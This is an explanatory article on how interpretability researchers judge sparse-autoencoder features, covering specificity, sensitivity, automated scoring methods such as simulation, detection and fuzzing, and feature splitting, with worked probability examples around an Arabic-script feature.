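# How to judge the features extracted from a neural network: specificity, sensitivity, causal effect and difference from single neurons

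## Features, neurons and the four tests

A feature is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that researchers extract in the hope that it represents something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script. Extracting features is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until the network does its task well. Nobody designs the computation those weights perform, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

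A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It has a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a long list of numbers. In the MLP layers, which matter most here, each number is the activity of one neuron, a built-in unit of the network. A layer of 512 neurons gives 512 numbers per token, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A feature can be any direction in that space, meaning any fixed mixture of neurons, and its strength on a given token is a single number.

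Extraction methods produce thousands of features, and the hard part is knowing which to trust. Researchers test four things about a candidate feature: whether it fires only when its concept is present, whether it fires whenever the concept is present, whether changing its strength changes what the model does, and whether it differs from any individual neuron in the network.

### The trouble with neurons

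Reading neurons directly tends to fail, though it would take much less work than extracting features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example of why. In the paper's small language model, a single neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A researcher who sees that neuron fire learns only that the text is one of at least four unrelated things. Switching it off is no more informative, because the change could disturb the model's handling of all four.

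Such a neuron is called polysemantic, or "many-meaning". Image networks have them too. One neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces the early habit of studying single neurons to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. Researchers later found polysemantic neurons in both artificial networks and brains.

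The case against neurons is weaker now than it was in 2023. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, which are small sets of internal parts that suffice for a given behaviour. For making a verb agree with its subject, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to produce nearly all of the behaviour, and circuits built from extracted features were no smaller. Part of the improvement came from reading the neurons before the MLP layer's final matrix mixes them together. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, after the mixing, and this change made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

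A transcoder is an extraction method that predicts a layer's output from its input using a few active features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 publicly available transcoders and found that near-copies of single neurons make up a large share of the features active in late layers, often around half. At their strongest firings, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but when the sample covered the whole range of firing strengths, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably further than the features' scores. How bad a unit the neuron is therefore depends on how much of its weaker activity one wants to explain, and anyone who wants to know what an arbitrary firing means still faces the problem of the four-topic neuron.

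### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for why training would make the same neuron respond to both Korean and HTTP requests. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one network to compress five made-up features, of varying importance, into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored extra features in the same two dimensions, with directions no longer all at right angles.

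Packing in extra features causes interference. If two features' directions are not at right angles, a strong firing of one looks like a faint firing of the other. The toy networks could still work because a small negative offset pushed these faint false firings below zero, and the last step, called a ReLU, then replaced every negative number with zero. Interference is also less frequent when features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur together. A network without the ReLU step never packed in extra features.

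If a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons must serve several features. But a neuron can serve several features even if the layer does not hold more features than neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes superposition as one explanation of many-meaning neurons, not another name for them. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a many-meaning neuron without superposition. Their example is a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. Cross-entropy loss, the penalty used in training language models, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token.

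If the neuron fires on A alone, the model always gets A right but must split its probability evenly among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model can always narrow the answer to two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. This argument, along with failed attempts to train networks whose neurons each respond to a single feature, persuaded Bricken and colleagues to decompose trained networks instead.

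Researchers have not settled whether superposition is literally true of large models. Sharkey and colleagues ask whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or just useful in practice, and Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether networks are really made of features.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activity from a few active features at a time. Bricken and colleagues write the target as

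x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the layer's activity on one token, a list with one number per neuron. The vector b is a fixed offset, the same for every token. Each dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a list of the same length as x, scaled to length one. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this token, which is zero or positive, and the symbol Σᵢ means adding up over all the features. In words: start from the offset, add each feature's direction in proportion to its strength, and the result should come close to what the neurons were actually doing. The whole set of features is the dictionary, or decomposition. (Some papers call the features "latents", to keep the product of the method apart from whatever is really in the network.)

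The SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. To compute the strengths, the encoder subtracts an offset from x, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, adds a second offset and applies a ReLU, which leaves most strengths at exactly zero. The decoder then computes the sum in the equation. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths.

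That penalty is needed to choose among the many ways of rebuilding x. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096, which has eight times as many directions as the layer has neurons. With that many directions, infinitely many combinations of strengths would rebuild the same x. The penalty favours combinations with little total strength, which in practice leaves few features active.

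Nothing in this training procedure measures whether features are meaningful. An SAE can reach a low error with features that no one can name, or with features that reflect patterns in the training text but play no part in the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE had worked and reported that they found nothing satisfactory.

### Three conditions and five claims

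They instead list three conditions under which a decomposition would be useful for understanding a network. First, people must be able to interpret when each feature is active, with a description that stays accurate on varied text, including text invented to test it. Second, people must be able to interpret how changing a feature's strength affects later parts of the network, and this interpretation must be consistent with the first description. Third, the features together must account for a large part of what the layer does, measured by how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the layer's real activity.

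These conditions concern a whole dictionary. For a single feature, such as the one for Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues try to establish five claims:

1. When the feature is on, the concept is usually present (specificity).
2. When the concept is present, the feature is usually on (sensitivity).
3. The feature causes appropriate behaviour downstream.
4. The feature does not correspond to any neuron.
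5. A similar feature appears when one applies the same method to a different model.

The claims and the conditions overlap only partly. Specificity and sensitivity together make the first condition more precise, and the third claim, about causal effect, matches the second condition. The third condition has no counterpart for a single feature, because one feature in thousands explains almost none of what a layer does. The fourth claim, that the feature differs from any single neuron, matches none of the conditions, and a decomposition made up entirely of clean neurons would satisfy all three. This claim addresses the suspicion that the SAE has merely picked out an unusually tidy neuron, though Bricken and colleagues accept that some genuine features might line up with neurons. The fifth claim concerns whether features recur across models, and a feature can meet the other four without recurring.

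### An older triad

Bricken and colleagues relate their first condition to three standards from earlier work on images. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in InceptionV1 that fire on curved lines, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. Many researchers doubted that such neurons detected something as simple as curves, so the paper split "this neuron detects curves" into separate claims.

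*Causality* meant that the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that often appears with curves. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the neurons showed clocks, so it could have been responding to clocks rather than curves. Cammarata and colleagues generated images to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible and got curves every time. They also traced its firings on real photographs back to neurons in the previous layer.

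*Generality* meant that the neuron responds to curves of many kinds. Here they drew artificial curves and varied the radius, orientation and colour.

*Purity* meant that the neuron has no meaningful second job. To test it, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on them, and the team then compared the labels with the activity. (A fourth claim, *family*, was about the group: between them, the neurons cover all orientations.)

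Purity is a forerunner of specificity, and generality is a forerunner of sensitivity, though generality is about the kinds of curve a neuron responds to and sensitivity is about how many occurrences a feature responds to. The meaning of causality changed more between 2020, when it concerned what in the input makes the neuron fire, and 2023, when it concerned what the feature does to the output. A feature could easily pass one of these causal tests and fail the other.

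### Two conditional probabilities

Let F be the event that a feature fires on a token (its strength is above zero), and C the event that the concept is present there. Specificity is P(C | F), the probability that the concept is present given that the feature fires. Sensitivity is P(F | C), the probability that the feature fires given that the concept is present. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of a later paper from the same company, interprets "specificity" the same way.

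Interpretability researchers use "specificity" for what statisticians call precision. In statistics and medical testing, specificity is the true-negative rate, P(not F | not C), such as the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Sensitivity, also known as recall, means the same to both groups. Some recent work, such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known contents, avoids the confusion by scoring each feature on precision and recall.

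A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose 1,300 of 1,000,000 tokens are in Arabic script, and a feature fires on 1,000 tokens, 810 of them Arabic.

| | Arabic script | Other text | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature fires | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Feature does not fire | 490 | 998,510 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

| Rate | Probability | Calculation | Value |
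| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity (precision) | P(C \| F) | 810 / 1,000 | 81% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | P(F \| C) | 810 / 1,300 | 62% |
| True-negative rate | P(not F \| not C) | 998,510 / 998,700 | 99.98% |

The true-negative rate is nearly perfect, but it would be for almost any feature that rarely fires, and a feature that never fired would score 100%. A much worse feature that fired on 10,000 tokens, including all 1,300 Arabic ones, would still have a true-negative rate of 99.1%, even though 87% of its firings would be on non-Arabic tokens.

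Specificity and sensitivity also constrain each other. By the definition of conditional probability, sensitivity divided by specificity equals P(F) / P(C), the number of times the feature fires divided by the number of times the concept occurs. A feature that fires 1,000 times therefore cannot have a sensitivity above 77% for the 1,300 Arabic tokens, even if its specificity is 100%.

Specificity also depends on the choice of text. If Arabic were ten times as common and the feature still fired on 62% of Arabic tokens and the same tiny fraction of other tokens, its specificity would rise from 81% to about 98%. A specificity score therefore means little unless one knows how common the concept was in the text used to measure it.

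## Specificity: does the feature fire only for its concept?

To measure specificity, researchers need to know where the concept really occurs, and for most concepts they have no reliable way to find out. Arabic script is an exception because Unicode, the standard that gives every text character a number, puts Arabic characters in a few known ranges. Bricken and colleagues chose Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data in ordinary letters and digits) because a simple program can recognise them. They acknowledge cherry-picking features that were easy to analyse.

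### The Arabic script test

For each concept they wrote a computational proxy, a formula that scores how strongly a string of text s suggests the concept:

score(s) = log [ P(s | concept) / P(s) ]

P(s | concept) is the probability of the string s in text that matches the concept, and P(s) is its probability in all the training text. A positive score means the string is more typical of the concept than of text in general.

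For Arabic, Bayes' rule turns the fraction into P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic), which is easier to estimate. The denominator is the share of training tokens that are Arabic, 0.13%. Bricken and colleagues set the numerator to 1 if every character in s is Arabic and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. With natural logarithms, an all-Arabic string scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6, while a string with even one Latin letter scores about −16. Some tokens contain only half of an Arabic letter, so for those they sampled occurrences of the token and used the proportion that came from Arabic text. Because a feature may also fire more strongly towards the end of a long Arabic passage, they scored several strings ending at each token and kept the highest score.

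The formula must be used in its original form for DNA, which the researchers modelled as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. Under this model, the token "CAT" has probability 1/64 in DNA, far higher than in ordinary text, so an article about pets would be mistaken for DNA. To avoid this, they always scored at least two tokens together.

They then recorded the feature's strength on a large sample of tokens, drew a histogram of the strengths above zero, and coloured each bar by the proxy scores of its tokens. Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 25% among the weakest firings and 98% among those above a strength of 5.

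A specificity of 81% is high for a concept as rare as Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the text. Dividing the specificity by this base rate gives the lift, P(C | F) / P(C), which is 0.81 / 0.0013, or about 620. Arabic is about 620 times as common where the feature fires as in the text overall. Even the weakest firings have a lift of about 190, so they are strong evidence of Arabic script, although three quarters of them fall on something else.

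Some of the off-concept firings are probably errors in the proxy. The Arabic proxy counts punctuation as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. Bricken and colleagues read a sample of the cases where the DNA feature and its proxy disagreed, and found that the feature was right in all but two. For instance, many people write DNA in groups of three letters separated by spaces, and the proxy doesn't count the spaces as part of the DNA.

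They tested specificity more carefully than sensitivity because they thought it mattered more for ruling out many meanings. A unit with many meanings, like the four-topic neuron, fires on clearly unrelated things. A feature that fires only in one rare context cannot be such a unit, no matter how often it fails to fire in that context. The Arabic feature, for example, misses some Arabic tokens. The argument works only if the concept is narrow. Every feature has perfect specificity for the concept "text", but the lift is only 1 because all the input is text.

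### Why the strongest examples mislead

A quicker way to interpret a neuron or a feature is to read the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for a common theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be badly misleading. They studied BERT, a Google language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and sorted several collections of sentences by one of those numbers, neuron 221 in the last layer. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked what various songs meant. In sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones reported historical events with their dates, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had looked at only one collection would have been confident in a wrong description of the neuron.

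Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons, 82% of the sets that came from random directions in BERT's activity, and 14% of the random sets. Because random directions did as well as neurons, finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron means something.

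Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the layout of BERT's representations. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and to share a topic, whether or not the direction means anything.

The result does not transfer directly to sparse autoencoders. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, while an SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so it is meaningful to examine all of its firings. Top examples can still mislead. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to have one meaning at their strongest firings but turn out to have several when weaker firings are included. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons with transcoder features suggests the same.

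One remedy is to sample evenly across firing strengths. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each feature's maximum into 11 bands of equal width and drew examples from all of them. One member of the team scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The scale ran up to 14 and combined the annotator's confidence in a description, how well the firings and the effects on the output matched it, and how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could form no hypothesis about it, and the median feature band scored 12. Weaker bands matched the descriptions less well than stronger ones. Because bands of equal width can hold very different numbers of firings, an average over bands does not estimate P(C | F) and can be higher or lower than it.

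Another remedy is to count every firing but weight it by its strength. Suppose a feature fires 810 times on Arabic with an average strength of 4, and 190 times on other text with an average strength of 0.5. Its unweighted specificity is 81%, but Arabic accounts for 97% of the total strength (3,240 out of 3,335). Bricken and colleagues plotted the real Arabic feature this way, borrowing the idea from *Curve Detectors*, and found that most of the total strength came from Arabic text.

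Weighting by strength makes sense if strong firings affect the model more. In the one-layer model they studied, a feature's effect on the scores of possible next tokens is proportional to its strength, apart from a rescaling step. They concede that the argument is not conclusive for deeper models. Neither remedy solves the problem of neuron 221, because a sample can cover every strength and still come from a single kind of text.

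### What the weak firings might be

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They too found that features become less specific as they fire more weakly, and suggested several possible reasons.

A feature's firing strength might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, so the feature would fire weakly in doubtful cases. Strength might instead reflect how typical an example is of the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Interference between features would also produce weak firings, as it did in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, and the SAE might have separated two features imperfectly. The description of the feature might also be slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues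 describe one feature as "transit infrastructure" because it fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. But it also fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts, so perhaps it has more to do with getting through or across something than with transport.

Specificity that rises with activation strength, as the Arabic feature's does from 25% to 98%, is compatible with interference, a concept with fuzzy edges, and low confidence. Reading the off-concept examples is more informative, because interference should produce firings on unrelated topics, fuzzy edges should produce them on related topics, and low confidence should produce them on ambiguous text.

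Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about weak firings. They observed that rounding them down to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. But a cutoff that removes correct firings also lowers sensitivity. For example, a quarter of the Arabic feature's weakest firings are on Arabic text.

### Concepts that no formula captures

Most features respond to concepts that can't be identified by a Unicode range. If a feature fires on only a few different tokens, we can count the tokens at each activation strength. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) does this for a feature that fires mostly on apostrophes, particularly at higher strengths. But neither counting tokens nor writing a proxy would work for a feature about a broader topic, such as fantasy games.

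Templeton and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They gave Claude 3 Opus a description of a feature and texts on which the feature had fired, and asked it to grade the match:

- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole text.
- 1: it is related to the text, but only vaguely, or not near the token where the feature fired.
- 2: it is loosely related to that token, or related to the text near it.
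- 3: it cleanly identifies the text that made the feature fire.

They graded roughly 1,000 firings for each of four features, chosen for their simple descriptions, and checked some of the grades by hand. The strong firings all matched the descriptions well. When they applied the rubric to randomly chosen features and neurons, the features were significantly more specific than the neurons.

Because the judge sees only texts on which the feature fired, the rubric comes close to a graded version of P(C | F). It shares the weakness that a vague description can score well. For example, "English prose" accurately describes many texts. The definition of the lowest grade mentions the general distribution of text on the internet, but nobody computes a lift.

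Inputs that nearly match a feature's description are a good way to expose a description that is too vague or slightly off. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It could have been a feature for Python, for typos or for bugs. The feature also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an English request for directions. It fired again on a division by zero with nothing misspelled. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code. Each test separated two descriptions that fitted the original example equally well, but a person had to devise it, which is not practical for millions of features.

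### Explain, then predict

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) automated both writing descriptions of neurons and scoring them. GPT-4 receives texts on which a neuron fires, with the strength on each token, and writes a short description. Given only that description and other texts, GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Later papers call this method simulation scoring. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

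Bricken and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Claude made 540 predictions per feature, and its predictions were significantly more accurate for features than for neurons.

Low specificity and low sensitivity both lower a correlation score, by amounts that depend on the texts in the test. The score does not show which of the two lowered it.

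*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about 2001. The scores from GPT-4 were based on ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest firings and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the mistake can show up only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If a fraction p of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. If p is one in a thousand, the wrong description gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

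Huang and colleagues then audited 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To test sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fitted the description and put them into sentences. To test specificity, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered it. Average sensitivity was 64% and average specificity was 50%. One neuron, described as firing on days of the week, also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these neurons, GPT-4's score had a correlation of −0.1 with the audit's combined measure, so it was almost useless for telling which descriptions were better.

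Huang and colleagues report these figures under swapped names. They treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so their "recall" is the share of firings that the description covers, which is the neuron's specificity, and their "precision" is the neuron's sensitivity. Most work on automated scoring follows the same convention.

### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting how strongly a feature fires on every token is expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced this with yes-or-no questions, which cost at most a fifth as much. In *detection*, a language model is given a description and a text and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the text. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are already marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones the feature fires on. A description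 that gets the tokens right but the context wrong can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. An example is "the word 'stop'" for a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

When comparing ways of writing descriptions, Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 texts where it fired and 100 where it did not. To choose the active texts, they ranked the feature's firings by strength, divided them into tenths, and took the same number from each tenth. This preserves the natural mix of strong and weak firings, which sampling equally from bands of equal width would not.

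Accuracy on such a test is the average of two rates. If the judging model makes no mistakes, the share of active examples it recognises is P(C | F), the feature's specificity. The share of inactive examples it rejects is P(not C | not F), which depends on sensitivity, but only weakly when the concept is rare. To see how weakly, take the earlier hypothetical feature that fires on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens, 810 of them Arabic, and treat each token as one example:

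| Test | Active examples recognised | Inactive examples rejected | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,300 Arabic tokens (sensitivity 62%), random inactive examples | 81% | 99.95% | 90.5% |
| 13,000 Arabic tokens (sensitivity 6%), random inactive examples | 81% | 98.8% | 89.9% |
| 1,300 Arabic tokens (sensitivity 62%), half of the inactive examples chosen to be Arabic | 81% | 50% | 65.5% |

A tenfold drop in sensitivity lowers the feature's detection score by less than one point. Harder inactive texts lower it by 25 points, although neither the feature nor its description has changed. Detection scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both chose their inactive texts in the same way.

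In a 2024 account of the same methods, the research group EleutherAI warned that random inactive texts are a weak test of whether a description is too broad. It proposed taking inactive examples from texts that activate features with similar directions, since those features are likely to fire on similar text. A random page will almost never contain "stop", but a neighbouring feature might fire on "stop" in other phrases, and those would show that the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. The group's early attempts at this did not fully account for similar features firing together. In fuzzing, the judging model also failed to spot wrongly marked tokens, even though the researchers had marked them at random.

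Bricken and colleagues' test over-represented texts on which the feature fires. The principled correction is to weight each text by how common its type is. But their features typically fire on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, so almost all the weight went to random texts on which the feature was inactive. A description could then score well by predicting almost no activity, and a few false positives were enough to ruin a good description's score. Many features' scores fell to nearly zero. With a realistic mixture of texts, the score therefore mostly reflects how well a description predicts inactivity. Adding more texts on which the feature fires reduces this problem but makes the score depend on the researcher's choices.

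The choice of examples also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from top examples alone were concise and good at ruling out texts where the feature was inactive, but missed many of its weaker firings. Descriptions written from the whole range covered more of the weak firings but were sometimes too broad to be informative. The same feature can therefore have low specificity under a narrow description and high specificity under one that is loose or lists several concepts.

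To check the automated scores, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted some 700 texts, on a four-point scale much like Templeton and colleagues' rubric. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations*, criticise existing crowdsourced evaluations as noisy and costly, and as unreliable because they typically show people only the strongest firings. They propose cheaper ways to collect ratings without this limitation. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) instead proposes writing the descriptions in a structured language rather than free English. This could help with specificity in particular, because two judges are much more likely to disagree about whether a text is "related to transit infrastructure" than about whether it matches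 a pattern.

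## Sensitivity: does the feature fire whenever its concept is present?

The Arabic script feature does not fire on all Arabic script. In a random sample of Arabic text, Bricken and colleagues found five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", on which the feature did not fire. Another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. Similarly, when the model splits a letter into two tokens, the main feature fires only on the token that completes the letter, and a different feature fires on the token that begins it.

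Measuring sensitivity requires texts that contain the concept, collected without regard to whether the feature fires on them. Someone who reads only the texts on which the feature fires can't find the cases where the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire.

### What a correlation with the proxy can show

For the four concepts that a simple program can recognise, the computational proxy identifies texts that contain the concept. Bricken and colleagues computed the correlation between each feature's strength and its proxy, using 40 million tokens for the Arabic feature.

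| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Known sources of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy misses DNA written with spaces or punctuation; the feature may skip the first few tokens of a sequence |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features fire on "al-" and on the first part of split letters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature fires on the byte that begins most Hebrew letters |
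| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal strings; another feature fires on single digits |

A correlation depends on both sensitivity and specificity. If the feature and the proxy were both either on or off, and both were rare, the correlation would be close to √(specificity × sensitivity). The hypothetical Arabic feature with a specificity of 81% and a sensitivity of 62% would have a correlation of about 0.71. Real features vary in strength, so one can't calculate an exact sensitivity from the correlation of 0.74, but the formula shows how errors in the proxy lower the correlation.

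Base64 is the clearest case. Its proxy accepts strings of letters, digits and two symbols, so it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F. The model has a separate feature for hexadecimal. If a feature fired on every base64 token and nothing else, but half of what the proxy accepted was hexadecimal, the feature's measured sensitivity would be 50% and its correlation with the proxy about 0.71, even though it had made no mistakes. Bricken and colleagues think this kind of error explains most of the low base64 figure, though they did not measure how much of it comes from the digits that their feature does miss.

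The DNA proxy errs in the other direction by failing to recognise DNA written with spaces, which lowers the measured specificity but has little effect on sensitivity. The only genuine misses in the sample occurred when the feature began to fire one token after the proxy did.

### Searching for the concept in ordinary text

A concept like neuroscience has no proxy, and Templeton and colleagues reported more trouble with sensitivity than with specificity. It is hard to write texts about a concept without favouring some kinds of text over others, and many features may represent something narrower than their descriptions suggest. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average strength of any feature in every language. This is encouraging, but an encyclopedia's opening sentence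 is a very easy test. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's strength on each occurrence, which would be a harder test and take almost no effort.

Two months later, a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a similar test for broader concepts. For each concept, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rate the concept's relevance to each from 0 to 10. They then counted how many of the snippets rated 9 or 10 made the feature fire. They could test brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, but the Golden Gate Bridge was too rare.

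A feature counted as firing on a snippet if it was active on even one token, but the three features still mostly failed to fire. The brain sciences feature missed a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scars, the tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat, and the transit feature missed a discussion of tunnel-boring machines.

The three features ranked somewhere in the top 0.1% to 10% of the dictionary for their concepts, so other features were more sensitive. One of these, a feature for the history of tourist attractions, fired in every top-rated snippet about attractions. But the feature that fired on the most brain science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they concerned the brain. Choosing features by sensitivity alone can favor overly broad ones, since a feature that fired on every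 token would rank first for every concept.

What these misses mean depends on whether one blames the feature or its description. "Brain sciences" is a label that people wrote after looking at the feature's firings. If the feature really represents something narrower, such as popular writing about the brain, its silence on a molecular biology paper is correct and the label is wrong. (The sensitivity figure from Huang and colleagues' audit has the same ambiguity.)

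### Testing a feature without describing it

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the problem by leaving the description out. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of ordinary text and collect 15 short texts on which the feature fires. Ten are the strongest firings, and five come from a random draw that favours stronger ones. Each text consists of the token that fired with ten tokens on either side.
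2. Give the 15 texts to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the active tokens marked, and ask for 10 new texts that share whatever the examples have in common.
3. Run the new texts through the original model. The share of them on which the feature fires is its sensitivity score.

When Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to the request in early trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

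The method applies only to features that fire often enough to supply 15 texts and keep firing on at least 90% of those texts after the rest of the document is cut away. These filters removed 35% of features on average in dictionaries of 4,000 to 65,000 features. In a collection of larger dictionaries, the share removed rose from 51% at 65,000 features to 79% at a million. The scores therefore describe fairly common features that need little context, which are a minority in the widest dictionaries.

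In one dictionary of a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed the filters, and most of these had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. A feature with a good interpretability score is therefore unlikely to have poor sensitivity, but it is possible, and the score does not identify the exceptions.

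Some generated texts may have failed to fire the feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote them badly. To check, annotators compared individual texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to fire the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the 24 real texts that had fired it. With so few texts, the four-point difference means little. The annotators were not just being lenient, because they rated all 16 texts written for some other feature as weakly related or unrelated.

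This check rules out careless writing, but can't rule out that both the language model and the annotators missed a distinction. One of Bricken and colleagues' base64 features seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the strings and found that it fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Someone shown 15 such strings and asked for ten more would probably write random ones, and another person would call them indistinguishable from the originals.

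Eight features had an interpretability score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. Three of them may have failed because the generated texts opened with the words meant to fire the feature. Features can depend on earlier words, and those texts had none.

The score also differs slightly from P(F | C). It measures how reliably a feature fires on texts like its own examples, and it counts whole texts rather than tokens. The Arabic feature would probably score very well, since almost any Arabic sentence contains some token on which it fires. Its failures to fire on "al-" show up only in a token-by-token count.

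Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow. Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities of 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tried. Among dictionaries of the same size, those that let more features be active at once had higher sensitivity.

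### Splitting

Features in wide dictionaries miss some instances of their concepts partly because of feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace a broad one. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 features, a single feature seems to fire on all base64 text. With 4,096 features there are three: one prefers letters, one prefers digits, and one fires on base64 that encodes text. With 16,384 there are many more. Templeton and colleagues saw a San Francisco feature split into two and then eleven as the dictionary grew from 1 million to 4 million to 34 million features.

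The division between letters and digits helps the model predict the next token. The tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a token that is a single digit won't be followed by another digit. Consistent with this, the digit feature boosts digits much less than the letter feature does.

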